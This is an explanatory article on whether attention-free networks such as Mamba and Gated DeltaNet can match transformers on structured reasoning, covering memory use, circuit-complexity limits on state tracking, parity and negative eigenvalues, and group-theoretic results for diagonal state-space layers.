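# Can attention-free neural networks match transformers on structured reasoning tasks?

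## What is being compared, and what matching would mean

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence, most often text, by comparing each element with the elements before it. The layer that makes these comparisons is called attention, and nearly every large language model relies on it. A smaller family of networks works without attention. The best known are state-space models such as Mamba, which read a sequence one element at a time and carry forward a summary of fixed size. These networks take little computation to run on long inputs, and the better ones predict ordinary text about as well as transformers of similar size. Tasks with exact rules, such as adding up a column of digits, tracking the cards as a deck is shuffled, or solving a Sudoku, are a harder test because a single mistake makes the answer wrong. Whether attention-free networks match transformers depends partly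 on the task and partly on how matching is defined.

### Attention and its growing memory

Both kinds of network work on tokens: words, pieces of words, digits or grid cells, each of which the network converts into a list of numbers, or vector. In an attention layer every token's vector yields three more: a query, a key and a value. For the output at position $i$, the layer multiplies that position's query with the key of each position up to $i$, which gives one score per position. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the output is the mix of the values under those weights. In the notation of Sieber, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Differences in Foundation Models*, and without a scaling constant, this is

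$$y_i=\sum_{j\le i}\frac{e^{q_i\cdot k_j}}{\sum_{m\le i}e^{q_i\cdot k_m}}\,v_j .$$

Suppose a piece of code contains "x = 7" and, a thousand tokens later, "print(x)". Attention can match a query at "print(x)" to a key at the assignment and retrieve the 7 directly, regardless of the distance between them.

Any later query might match any earlier key, so a model generating text with attention keeps all past keys and values in the KV cache, which grows with every token. The number of comparisons grows even faster, roughly quadrupling when the text doubles in length. In *Mamba*, Gu and Dao (2023) attribute both the strength and the inefficiency of attention to the fact that it does not compress its context at all.

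### A recurrence run by hand

A state-space model (SSM) compresses. The idea comes from control theory, where engineers describe a machine by a hidden state that each new input nudges. At every token the layer updates its state $h$ and reads an output $y$ from it:

$$h_t=a_t h_{t-1}+B_t x_t,\qquad y_t=C_t h_t .$$

Here $x_t$ is the incoming token, $a_t$ sets how much of the old state the layer keeps, $B_t$ sets how the token enters the state, and $C_t$ sets what the layer reads out. *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives essentially this form for Mamba-2, the second version of the architecture.

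In the smallest case, the state is a single number. Gu and Dao prove that a stripped-down Mamba layer then reduces to $h_t=(1-g_t)h_{t-1}+g_t x_t$, where the gate $g_t$ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the current token. In the terms above, $a_t$ is $1-g_t$, $B_t$ is $g_t$ and $C_t$ is 1. The table shows this recurrence applied to the four tokens 6, 0, 0, 2, where the zeros are filler, starting from an empty state. It compares a gate fixed at one half with a gate computed from the token as $\sigma(5x-10)$, where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function that maps any number to between 0 and 1.

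| Token | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State, gate fixed at 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.375 |
| Gate computed from the token | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| State with that gate | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 4.00 |

With the fixed gate, the 6 fades from the state as the layer reads the filler zeros. The computed gate closes on the zeros, so the 6 stays in the state until the 2 arrives and the layer averages them to 4. A single token 4 would have left the same state, and nothing later in the sequence can recover which input produced it. An attention layer would still have both the 6 and the 2 in its cache. Real SSM layers carry far more than one number, which delays this problem but does not eliminate it.

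Gu and Dao call the difference between the two runs selection. Earlier SSMs such as S4 used the same $a$, $B$ and $C$ at every step. Mamba computes $B$, $C$ and a step size from the token, and the step size determines $a$. Gu and Dao tested the effect of selection on a task called selective copying, in which the network must reproduce a few marked tokens scattered at random among fillers. Replacing the S4 layer in a plain network with a selective one raised accuracy from 18.3% to 97.0%. The full Mamba design reached 99.8%.

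Selection had a price. With constant coefficients, an SSM can process a whole training text at once as a convolution, and once the coefficients vary it cannot. Gu and Dao fell back on another property of linear updates, which is that two of them in a row make a third:

$$a_2(a_1h+b_1)+b_2=(a_2a_1)\,h+(a_2b_1+b_2).$$

A graphics chip can therefore merge neighbouring steps in pairs, then merge the pairs, instead of processing tokens one at a time. Older recurrent networks, such as the LSTM of 1997, put a nonlinear function inside the loop, which prevents this merging and makes them slow to train on long texts.

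SSMs are one kind of linear recurrent network, which carries a fixed-size state forward by a linear update. Another important kind is Gated DeltaNet (GDN), whose state is a matrix that acts as a small table of keys and values. A new token can overwrite the value stored under its key and, in one variant, swap two stored items.

### Which networks count as attention-free

A network is attention-free if it contains no attention layers, and a hybrid if it keeps even a few. Researchers usually build hybrids to fix weaknesses like those reported in *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024), where pure state space models (SSMs) had trouble with MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and with Phonebook, which asks for one entry from a long list of names and numbers. Lahoti and colleagues list several large hybrids that now match pure transformers while needing far fewer resources to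 run. Those results are not evidence that attention-free networks can match transformers, because the few attention layers may be doing what the recurrent layers cannot.

Tree-structured networks combine parts into larger parts along a tree. For example, in (3 + 4) × 2, such a network would merge the 3 and the 4, then merge the result with the 2. The network is attention-free if its merging step doesn't use attention.

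Some layers are harder to classify, and it helps that *Hydra* (Hwang, Lahoti and colleagues, 2024) describes different layers in a common way. Most layers that move information between positions amount to multiplying the sequence by a square matrix of weights, where $m_{ij}$ is the influence of position $j$ on position $i$. Architectures differ in where the weights come from.

| Layer | Weight $m_{ij}$ | Do the weights depend on the tokens? | Cost for length $L$ | Attention-free? |
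|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax attention | softmax of query $i$ times key $j$ | Yes | $L^2$ | No |
| Linear attention | query $i$ times key $j$ | Yes | $L$ | Yes |
| Mamba | product of the coefficients between $j$ and $i$ | Yes | $L$ | Yes |
| Convolution (S4) | depends only on the distance from $j$ to $i$ | No | $L\log L$ | Yes |
| Fixed dense mixing (MLP-Mixer) | one learned number per pair of positions | No | $L^2$ | Yes |

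Linear attention is probably the most surprising entry, but despite its name it works as a linear recurrent network. It has queries, keys and values like ordinary attention but omits the exponential, which changes what the layer must store. The sum $\sum_j (q_i\cdot k_j)v_j$ equals $\left(\sum_j v_jk_j^{\top}\right)q_i$, and the part in brackets is a running total of fixed size, so the layer can discard each token after adding it in. Sieber and colleagues show that rewriting softmax attention in the same way would require a state with infinitely many entries. Lahoti and colleagues treat linear attention as the simplest member of the family that contains Mamba-2.

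MLP-Mixer is attention-free, but its compute still grows with the square of the input length, as attention's does. It also learns a separate weight for every pair of positions, so it runs at only one input length. This doesn't matter for 9 × 9 Sudoku, where the length is fixed, but it means the layer can't be tested on text longer than its training inputs.

### What a fixed state saves

*A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning* (2026) distinguishes transformers, which retain past tokens for direct access, from SSMs, which compress them into a recurrent state. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) compare the memory use of a transformer with that of a 7-billion-parameter model that has three GDN layers for every attention layer. At 32,000 tokens, one full attention layer in the transformer holds 512 MiB of keys and values, about 485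 times the 1.05 MiB that one GDN layer holds.

The attention layer has 32 heads, each storing a key and a value of 128 numbers, so every token adds 8,192 numbers to the cache. The GDN layer has 30 heads, each storing a 96 × 192 matrix, so its state stays at 552,960 numbers however long the input is. The cache overtakes this fixed state after 68 tokens, and at 64,000 tokens it would be twice the size given above. Sharing keys and values among heads reduces the layer's cache to 128 MiB, and also limiting attention to the latest 4,096 tokens reduces it to 16 MiB. A hybrid still needs the full cache for each full attention layer it keeps, so the three-to-one pattern needs about a quarter of the memory of four full attention layers.

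The small state limits how much a model can store. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) prove in *Repeat After Me* that a state of fixed size cannot copy arbitrarily long strings. Transformers have a different weakness. Merrill and colleagues explain why, under a standard conjecture, a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot follow some sequences of updates once they grow long enough.

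### The claim that opened the question

The question would have attracted little notice if attention-free networks had stayed well behind transformers on language. In 2023 Gu and Dao reported that Mamba, an attention-free network, had caught up. They trained models of about 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters on the Pile, a public collection of text, and compared them with "Transformer++", the strongest transformer recipe they knew of. Mamba predicted the next token as well as Transformer++ did, and they said it was the first attention-free network to do so. They also compared a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba with Pythia, a family of openly released transformers trained on the same text for the same 300 billion tokens. Mamba averaged 63.3% on a set of common-sense and language tests, against 59.1% for the Pythia model of equal size and 61.7% for one more than twice as large. This second comparison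 is weaker because Pythia did not follow the Transformer++ recipe.

Later work has not settled which architecture performs better, even on language. Lahoti and colleagues found that, at 1.5 billion parameters, the best version of Mamba-3 scored 2.2 percentage points higher than a transformer, and Mamba-2 scored a few tenths of a point higher. Merrill and colleagues used their own training recipe and a different measure. They found that, at about a billion parameters, pure Mamba-2 did clearly worse than the transformer and pure GDN did slightly better.

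Language modelling scores are a crude measure of reasoning. They average over every token in ordinary text, and few of those tokens require exact calculation, so two networks can have the same average score but perform very differently on those few tokens.

Structured reasoning tasks are those where fixed rules determine the right answer. In state tracking, the network computes the result of a series of updates applied in order. For example, given the digits 2, 1, 0, 3, 4 and the instruction to add modulo 5, the running totals are 2, 3, 3, 1, 0, and the network has to produce the last. Recall tasks require the network to return an item from earlier in the input, such as the 36th entry in a long list of bits. Nested expressions, such as brackets in arithmetic or logic, have to be worked out from the inside. Grid puzzles include Sudoku, mazes and ARC-AGI, where the solver must infer each puzzle's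 rule from a few worked examples. Structured reasoning also includes mathematics problems, for which the model usually writes out intermediate steps, called chain of thought. The natural score for all these tasks is exact accuracy, the share of problems whose whole answer is right. Token accuracy, the share of single output symbols that are right, can be high while exact accuracy is near zero.

### Four meanings of "match"

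Researchers who say that one architecture matches another have always held something equal, but rarely everything. *Looped Transformers* (2026) warns that models with equal parameter counts, training tokens or arithmetic operations may still differ in other resources, and that readers should not assume those are equal when a paper doesn't report them. Most of the literature uses "match" in one of four senses.

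People usually take matching to mean equal exact accuracy at equal parameters, the numbers a network learns in training. Models with the same size label can have different parameter counts. Merrill and colleagues found a slight lead for pure GDN at "1B" (0.677 bits per byte of text against 0.682, lower being better), but the GDN model had 1,549 million parameters and the model it was compared with had 1,279 million. They had matched width and depth rather than total parameters, and they caution readers about the difference. A lead of under 1% with 21% more parameters is weak evidence that GDN is better. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026) uses a more closely matched set from NVIDIA: a transformer, a hybrid and a pure Mamba-2 model, each with about 8 billion parameters and the same reported training data of 3.5 trillion tokens.

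Equal training data can mean that both networks saw the same examples, as those three did. A study can also compare how many examples each network needs. In *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) searched for the smallest training set with which at least one of 15 runs succeeded on each task, over 200,000 training runs in total. They found that data efficiency can depend on the format of the training examples. To add 20 numbers modulo 5, their transformer needed about 1,700 examples if it wrote the running totals after reading the whole input, and about 2 million if it had to give each total alongside the matching input token. The recurrent networks needed fewer examples with the second format than with the first. The main comparison also matched neither parameters nor depth, since it set a six-layer transformer against single-layer recurrent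 networks (LSTMs and a dense form of SSM, but not Mamba).

An equal inference budget gives both networks the same amount of computation or time to produce answers, so a faster one can make more attempts. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) equalised arithmetic operations on a task of finding and copying an earlier item, and four attention-free designs (S4, H3, Hyena and the GRU, an older recurrent network) stayed behind transformers even when deeper or wider. Paliotta, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Slow, Fast*, measured time in seconds. Measuring time favours models with small states, because with large batches or long texts a model spends much of its time loading its cache or state from memory, which operation counts don't include. However, timings depend on the hardware and the batch size.

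The last meaning of matching concerns inputs longer than those in training. A network should handle them if it has learned the rule, but will fail if it has learned something specific to the training lengths. *On the Generalization Properties of Selective State-Space Models for Filtering Tasks* (2026) gives a simple example from outside reasoning, predicting noisy signals. An SSM and a GPT-2 transformer were trained on sequences of length 30 and tested on sequences of length 50. They behaved similarly up to step 30, but after that the transformer's error rose while the SSM's stayed fairly stable. Attention itself may not be the cause, because standard GPT-2 learns a separate vector for each position, and training would not have updated the vectors for positions 31 to 50.

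The models of Paliotta and colleagues give different verdicts under different meanings. They started from Llama 3.2, a transformer, and distilled it into pure Mamba models, which is to say they trained the new networks to imitate the old one's internal signals and outputs. They then had teacher and student attempt problems from MATH, a set of competition questions, many times over, and counted a problem as covered if at least one attempt was right. For the same number of attempts, the Mamba students covered fewer problems than their teachers, even though the students were slightly larger. That is a failure to match at equal parameters. For the same number of seconds the students covered more at most budgets, since they could fit in many more attempts. (A covered problem is only useful to someone who can tell which attempt is right, but the distilled models also came out ahead for most budgets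 on the accuracy of a single final answer.)

The same pair cannot be compared fairly on training data. The students saw only 8 billion tokens, but they began with some of the teacher's weights and learned from its outputs, so they also benefited from the teacher's far longer training. Paliotta and colleagues did rule out the mathematics data used for distillation as an unfair advantage, since training the Llama models further on it changed their scores very little. The MATH comparison did not vary problem length relative to training length, so it does not test whether the models match on longer inputs.

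## Working out which state-tracking problems an architecture can express

In the shell game, a dealer hides a ball under one of several cups, swaps the cups in pairs and asks where the ball is. The player sees the ball only at the start, so they have to follow every swap. With five cups, this game is the standard hard case in the theory of state tracking. Suppose the cups start in the order A B C D E, and the dealer swaps places 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 4 and 2. The order becomes C B A D E, then C B E D A, then C D E B A. Cup E has moved from fifth place to third. If the dealer had made the first two swaps in the opposite order, E would have ended up first, so counting how often each swap occurred isn't enough.

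The 120 ways to rearrange five objects form a group called $S_5$, meaning that two rearrangements in a row make another rearrangement, and each can be undone by another. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, describe state tracking in these terms, with each token naming one update. They also show that some more familiar tasks include the five-cup game as a special case. In chess, for instance, a sequence of twelve moves can swap two pieces, with the other side making a filler move every second move, so anyone who can track the board can also track the cups. The same is true of a Python program that swaps list entries, or a story in which five people trade coins. The chess result applies when each move gives only the starting and target squares. Ordinary notation also names the piece, which may make tracking easier.

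An architecture can express a problem if some setting of its weights solves the problem for inputs of every length. Determining whether such weights exist requires a proof, and even if they do, training may not find them.

### TC0 and NC1

The proofs compare networks with logic circuits, which compute an answer from input bits using simple gates such as AND, OR and NOT. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to answer. Gates at the same depth can work at the same time, so depth measures how long a perfectly parallel machine would take.

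TC0 is the class of problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve using threshold gates. Constant depth means that if a circuit has depth 12 for ten input bits, it also has depth 12 for ten million. Polynomial size means that the number of gates grows at most polynomially with the number of input bits. Each gate can read any number of wires, and a threshold gate outputs 1 if at least $k$ of its inputs are 1, so one gate can check a count.

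In NC1, each gate reads at most two wires, and the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length. Such circuits are still very fast, because the logarithm is only 16 to 20 for inputs of 64,000 to a million tokens, as Merrill, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* Every TC0 problem is also in NC1, because a tree of two-input gates can do a threshold gate's counting.

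The five-cup game is in NC1 because its swaps can be combined in parallel. One part of the circuit works out the net effect of swaps 1 and 2 while another does the same for swaps 3 and 4, and the next round combines the results. Eight swaps take three rounds and a million take twenty. A TC0 circuit would have to finish in a fixed number of rounds, however many swaps there were. Threshold gates can do this for some problems, such as working out whether a light is on after many flips of its switch, because they only need to count the flips, in any order. Nobody has found a similar shortcut for the five-cup game.

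### Why neither transformers nor Mamba can track five cups

The argument begins by showing that the networks themselves fit inside TC0. Merrill and Sabharwal had already proved this for transformers with a fixed number of layers. For SSMs, Merrill and colleagues unroll the recurrence, so that the state at step $i$ becomes a sum over all earlier inputs:

$$h_i=\sum_{j\le i}\left(A_i A_{i-1}\cdots A_{j+1}\right)B_j x_j .$$

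The state can now be computed as a batch of products and one sum, rather than step by step. In S4 the matrix $A$ is the same at every step, so each product is a power of $A$. In Mamba the matrices change with the token, but they are diagonal, so each coordinate of the state has its own multiplier and the product reduces to multiplying ordinary numbers. Constant-depth circuits can compute these products and sums, and stacking a fixed number of layers keeps the depth constant.

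They also use a theorem David Barrington published in 1989, which shows that any problem in NC1 can be recast as a sequence of rearrangements of five objects. The five-cup game is therefore NC1-complete, meaning that a TC0 circuit for it would give TC0 circuits for everything in NC1, and the two classes would be the same. Most complexity theorists believe the classes differ. If so, no TC0 circuit can solve the game, and neither can any network that TC0 circuits can simulate.

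The result surprised people because researchers had promoted SSMs partly for their recurrence. Older, nonlinear recurrent networks can track five cups with a single layer. A linear network can too if it can use a different full matrix for each token. Each matrix can then represent its token's swap, and multiplying the matrices performs the swaps in order. The limit comes from using diagonal or constant matrices, which designers chose for speed.

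The argument depends on several assumptions. The number of layers must stay fixed as inputs grow; an earlier claim that linear SSMs can simulate any recurrent network relied on infinitely many layers. Precision must also be limited. Merrill and colleagues allow each number a multiple of $\log n$ bits for an input of length $n$, which is a looser limit than on real hardware, where the format is fixed at 16 or 32 bits. The network must answer in one pass, without writing out intermediate steps. The impossibility result concerns inputs of unbounded length, so it doesn't show that any particular network fails on 20 swaps, or on 200.

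The separation of TC0 from NC1 is also unproved. As of Merrill and colleagues' 2024 paper, nobody had shown that any polynomial-time problem lies outside TC0. In November 2026 Anthropic released a computer-checked proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) ranks the proof as the field's most important result of the year so far, but it doesn't separate TC0 from NC1.

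### What more layers can do

In everyday use, transformers follow variables through code and characters through stories, so the impossibility result seems to matter little in practice. This is partly because practical inputs are short, and a transformer's layers can do much of the necessary state tracking on short inputs.

The simplest case is parity, the light-switch problem of determining whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. If each layer merges neighbouring results in pairs, the number of results halves each time, so ten layers reduce 1,024 bits to a single answer and twenty would cover about a million bits. The depth needs to grow only as $\log_2 n$ for $n$ bits. The same pairing works for the five cups, since it relies only on two updates combining into one.

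That count assumes that one layer can do a whole round of merging. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) give a construction that uses realistic transformer layers and handles every regular language. Regular languages are the problems that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve in one pass over the input, and they include both parity and the cups. They calculate that 32 layers suffice for inputs of up to 107 tokens, and 80 layers for up to 440,000. These figures imply about four more layers for each doubling of length, so the construction would need around 45 layers for 1,024 tokens, rather than ten. Widening the network instead is much less efficient, because the width would have to grow faster than any polynomial in the input length.

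Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, explain why transformers need depth to track state. The state after one token depends on the state after the previous token, but a transformer layer can read only what the layer below has computed. Unless the network merges updates, each one pushes the state at least one layer higher, until no layers are left. A recurrent layer instead passes its state to the same layer at the next token.

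The lower layers also can't access a state held in the upper layers when they process later tokens. Mozer and colleagues illustrate this with the example of a man who takes his fishing pole to "the bank". In the model they describe, the upper layers represented the bank as a river bank, but the lower layers couldn't use that result when processing a later question about a cash machine, and the model answered as if it were a financial bank.

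So the objection is right about inputs of ordinary length. For those, the theory is better read as a requirement for more layers than as a proof that the architecture can't solve the problem. But as Mozer and colleagues point out, a proof that suitable weights exist doesn't show that training can find them.

### Parity needs a negative multiplier

Mamba cannot express parity with fixed-precision numbers, even though parity is a simpler problem than tracking the five cups. This limit doesn't follow from the argument above, because parity is in TC0.

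Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, give a recurrence that does compute parity, using a state of just one number. Each 0 leaves the state alone and each 1 replaces $h$ with $1-h$. In the form $h_t=a_th_{t-1}+b_t$, starting from 0, the input 1, 0, 1, 1 gives:

| Token | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier $a$ | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
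| Added term $b$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| State $h$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The final state is 1, and the input contains an odd number of ones. The table depends on the multiplier of −1. In Mamba-2 the multiplier is $e^{\Delta A}$, which always lies between 0 and 1 because $\Delta$ is positive and $A$ is negative. Suppose it is 0.5 and the input consists only of ones. The state then goes 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and on towards 2, while the correct answer keeps alternating between odd and even. After about a dozen tokens the state rounds to 2 in 16-bit precision, and from then on the output can't alternate.

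One could instead set the multiplier to 1, so that the state counts the ones, and have the layer's output function compute whether the count is odd. But the count keeps growing, and fp16, a common 16-bit format, can't represent 2,049, so the count would stick at 2,048. The output function would also have to change its answer each time the count rose by one, which Grazzi and colleagues expect to be hard to learn.

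Their theorem also covers networks that aren't diagonal, because it concerns the eigenvalues of the transition matrix, the factors by which it scales the directions it doesn't turn. For a diagonal matrix, these are the entries on the diagonal. A linear recurrent network with fixed precision and any finite number of layers can compute parity only if some transition has a negative or complex eigenvalue. The original DeltaNet, whose matrices aren't diagonal, fails this condition, as does Mamba. The fix is to replace each multiplier $s$ between 0 and 1 with $2s-1$, which lies between −1 and 1. This adds no computation. However, when a token repeats, real multipliers in a diagonal network can only make the state alternate between two values, so the network still can't count modulo 3.

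### How Gated DeltaNet swaps two entries

At each token, a Gated DeltaNet (GDN) layer multiplies its state matrix by $\alpha(I-\beta kk^{\top})$ and then adds new content. Here $k$ is the token's unit-length key, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are numbers between 0 and 1. Apart from the decay $\alpha$, this multiplication scales the part of the state along $k$ by $1-\beta$ and leaves everything at right angles to $k$ unchanged. When $\beta=1$, it erases what the layer had stored under that key to make room for a new value.

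The variant with negative eigenvalues uses $2\beta$ in place of $\beta$, so the part along $k$ can change sign as well as shrink. For the key $k=(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ and $\beta=1$, any two entries $a$ and $b$ change places:

$$(I-2kk^{\top})\begin{pmatrix}a\\b\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}a\\b\end{pmatrix}-(a-b)\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}b\\a\end{pmatrix}.$$

The multiplication turns the pair (3, 8) into (8, 3) because $k$ picks out the difference between the two entries, and reversing the sign of that difference swaps them. Without the 2, the layer can at most remove the difference, which turns (3, 8) into (5.5, 5.5), and no later step can recover which entry was which.

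For five cups the state needs five entries, and a swap of places $i$ and $j$ uses a key with $1/\sqrt2$ in place $i$, $-1/\sqrt2$ in place $j$ and zeros elsewhere. One layer can therefore follow the game for any number of swaps, which no fixed stack of Mamba or transformer layers can do if TC0 and NC1 differ. However, the input has to list the swaps one at a time. If each token stands for an arbitrary rearrangement of the five cups, the layer may need four swaps for a single token, since rearranging $n$ objects can take up to $n-1$ swaps. Grazzi and colleagues show that a layer can handle such tokens by multiplying several of these matrices per token, although the computation increases with the number of matrices. Spreading each rearrangement over several tokens would also work.

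The name GDN is used for versions with and without negative eigenvalues. Merrill and colleagues used the version with them in Olmo Hybrid, while Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear and Qwen 3.5 use a version without them.

In *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?*, Merrill and colleagues find that this extra power slows training only a little, even though a fixed-depth circuit can no longer simulate the network. They place DeltaNet and a similar network, RWKV-7, in PNC1, the class of problems solved by circuits of logarithmic depth that add and multiply numbers and then check the sign of the result. PNC1 probably goes slightly beyond NC1. For inputs of 64,000 to a million tokens, they estimate that this increases parallel running time by a factor of about three over NC1. Nonlinear recurrent networks can express still harder problems, but they probably need depth that grows with the square of the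 logarithm of the input length, which is 256 to 400 for these inputs.

### Rotation, and what a stack of diagonal layers can track

Mamba-3 uses a different method to track more than parity. Lahoti and colleagues made its state complex-valued, which amounts to treating each pair of numbers in the state as an arrow in a plane. The layer computes an angle from each token and turns the arrow by that angle. For parity, a 1 turns the arrow by half a circle and a 0 leaves it in place. For addition modulo 5, each digit $d$ turns it by $d\times72°$. The digits 2, 1, 0, 3, 4 from the earlier example take the arrow to 144°, 216°, 216°, 72° and 0°, which stand for the running totals 2, 3, 3, 1, 0.

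Lahoti and colleagues prove that the layer can apply the accumulated rotation to the vectors $B$, used to write to the state, and $C$, used to read from it, without rotating the state itself. Many transformers rotate their queries and keys in a similar way, using a method called rotary position embedding. In that method the angle depends only on a token's position, whereas in Mamba-3 it depends on the content of the tokens.

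Turns in a plane have one property that limits them: their order doesn't matter. Turning by 72° and then by 144° gives the same result as the reverse, whereas reordering swaps changes the outcome. Mathematicians call a group Abelian if order never matters in it. Shakerinava, Khavari and colleagues (2026), in *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking*, proved that a single diagonal layer with complex multipliers, at finite precision, can track Abelian groups and no others. They then determined exactly what stacking adds. A network of $k$ such layers can track a group $G$ exactly when $k$ steps lead up to it from $\{e\}$, the group that contains only the update that does nothing,

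$$\{e\}=N_0\trianglelefteq N_1\trianglelefteq\dots\trianglelefteq N_k=G,$$

and every factor $N_{i+1}/N_i$ is Abelian. The symbol $\trianglelefteq$ means that the group on the left is a normal subgroup of the one on the right. This is a smaller group of updates that sorts the larger group into classes, in such a way that the class of a combined update depends only on the classes of its parts. The classes then form a group of their own, and this is the factor. Mathematicians call the whole chain a subnormal series, and each layer tracks one factor.

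With three cups, the group is $S_3$, which has six rearrangements. Three are rotations, which move every cup round by the same number of places (possibly zero), and the other three are swaps. The rotations form a normal subgroup, and applying them in any order gives the same result. Rotations and swaps combine like even and odd numbers under addition, so two swaps make a rotation, and a swap with a rotation makes a swap. The rotation subgroup and the quotient formed by the two classes are both Abelian, so two layers suffice.

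Every rearrangement of the cups can be written as an optional swap of the first two followed by some number of rotation steps. The lower layer holds +1 or −1 and changes sign at each swap. The upper layer holds an angle, adding 120° for each rotation step if the lower layer is at +1 and subtracting 120° if it is at −1. Similarly, once someone flips over a triangle drawn on glass, clockwise turns look anticlockwise from the original side. The table starts with the cups in the order A B C and shows what happens when a swap comes before a single rotation step and when it comes after.

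| Updates | Order of the cups | Lower layer | Upper layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap, then rotate | B A C, then C B A | −1, then −1 | 0°, then −120° |
| Rotate, then swap | C A B, then A C B | +1, then −1 | 120°, then 120° |

The cups end in different orders, and the angles also end up different, although each layer only multiplies by a number of magnitude one. The upper layer can respond to the order of the inputs because its angle depends on the lower layer's state.

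Tracking four cups takes three layers, but the method fails for five because of $A_5$, the group of 60 rearrangements that take an even number of swaps. The only normal subgroups of $A_5$ are itself and $\{e\}$, so its only possible factor is $A_5$ itself, which isn't Abelian. No number of diagonal layers can track $A_5$ or the larger group $S_5$, which contains it.

This theorem doesn't rely on any conjecture about TC0 and NC1. It holds however powerful the functions that choose the multipliers and read the state are, so a stronger feed-forward part wouldn't help. It also settles whether an SSM can track $A_4\times\mathbb{Z}_5$, a test group used by Merrill and colleagues. The TC0 argument had left this open because TC0 circuits can track the group. The theorem shows that two diagonal layers with complex multipliers are enough. Mamba can't track the group at any depth, because its multipliers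 are real and the task includes counting modulo 5, which Grazzi and colleagues proved requires complex eigenvalues.

### Gates and precision

State tracking in groups covers only problems in which every update has an inverse. Many real updates, such as closing a file or overwriting a variable, destroy information and so have no inverse. Alsmann, Noori and Lange (2026), in *On the Expressiveness of State Space Models via Temporal Logics*, approach such problems through temporal logic, a language for statements about the order of events. Its basic operators are "yesterday" (at the previous token), "previously" (at some earlier token) and "since", as in "nobody has closed the file since the program opened it".

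Mamba's gates are well suited to computing "since": the layer sets a coordinate of the state when the opening event arrives, multiplies it by 1 while the condition holds, and multiplies it by 0 when the condition fails. Alsmann and colleagues generalize this into a method for translating any formula of this logic into an SSM, using more layers for more deeply nested formulas. S4 uses the same matrix for every token, so it can't clear its state in response to a particular one, and Alsmann and colleagues conjecture that it cannot express "since". However, S4 can track its position in the sequence modulo any number, using a constant matrix that moves every entry of the state one place round a cycle.

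| Transition matrix | Example | Bits per number | What it can express |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal, non-negative, chosen by the token | Mamba | Fixed | All three temporal operators, but not whether a string of identical tokens has even length |
| Diagonal, non-negative, chosen by the token | Mamba | Growing with $\log n$ | The above, plus comparisons between counts |
| The same at every step | S4 | Fixed | "Yesterday", "previously" and position modulo $m$ |
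| The same at every step | S4 | Growing with $\log n$ | The above, plus comparisons between counts |
| Any matrix, chosen by the token | Input-dependent S4 | Growing with $\log n$ | Every regular language, including the five cups |

Except for the even-length failure, the entries are lower bounds, so a network may be able to express more than its row lists. The even-length failure has the same cause as the parity failure: when the same token repeats and no multiplier is negative, the output must eventually settle. S4 can recognize even-length strings but still can't compute the parity of a string of mixed bits, because the state must flip only at the ones. Parity requires a multiplier that is negative (or complex) and also depends on the token, and neither Mamba nor S4 has both.

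In some rows, precision matters as much as the gates. With $\log n$ bits, a Mamba-style network can check whether a string consists of some number of a's, then the same number of b's, then the same number of c's. No machine with a fixed number of states can do this, and a network with a fixed number of bits is such a machine. Real models run at 16 or 32 bits, so the fixed-precision rows describe them better, except on inputs short enough for the counts to fit.

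Rounding also causes a problem that the expressibility proofs leave out, since they assume that each update produces exactly the right state. *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (Chung, Choi and Kim, 2026) examines what happens when updates are slightly off. It proves that when a linear network tracks states exactly, any sequence of updates that returns every state to where it started, such as two identical swaps, also preserves any error that would move one state towards another. For example, suppose that a network represents even and odd by the states +1 and −1, and that each 0 in the input, which should change nothing, adds 0.001 to the state. After 1,000 zeros, the state for "odd" has drifted from −1 to 0, halfway to the state for "even", and the network can no longer tell the two apart.

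A nonlinear recurrent network can avoid this, because its update can pull a state of −0.9 back towards −1 and a state of 0.9 towards +1. A linear update would have to shrink both by the same factor, bringing them closer together. The limit applies equally to Mamba, Mamba-3 and GDN with negative eigenvalues. Chung and colleagues conclude that solutions that are exact in theory work for only a limited number of steps in these networks in practice, and that the number depends on the size of the errors remaining after training.

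## Testing whether trained models track state

Researchers have to run a trained network to find out how many steps it can track correctly. In the usual experiment, they write a short program that generates random sequences of updates, such as swaps of cups or digits to add, and computes the correct state after each update. They train a network on sequences up to a certain length, then test it on new sequences, some of them longer. The program can generate as many sequences as they need, so the network can't succeed by memorizing examples.

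Scores from different experiments aren't always comparable. The strictest measure counts a sequence as correct only if the network gives the right state after every update, while other experiments score only the final state. Getting 90% of 20-step sequences right on the strictest measure requires about 99.5% accuracy on individual steps, if mistakes are independent, and 100-step sequences require about 99.9%. Tasks also differ in how often a random guess is right, which is 50% of the time for parity but only 20% for a variable that can hold five values.

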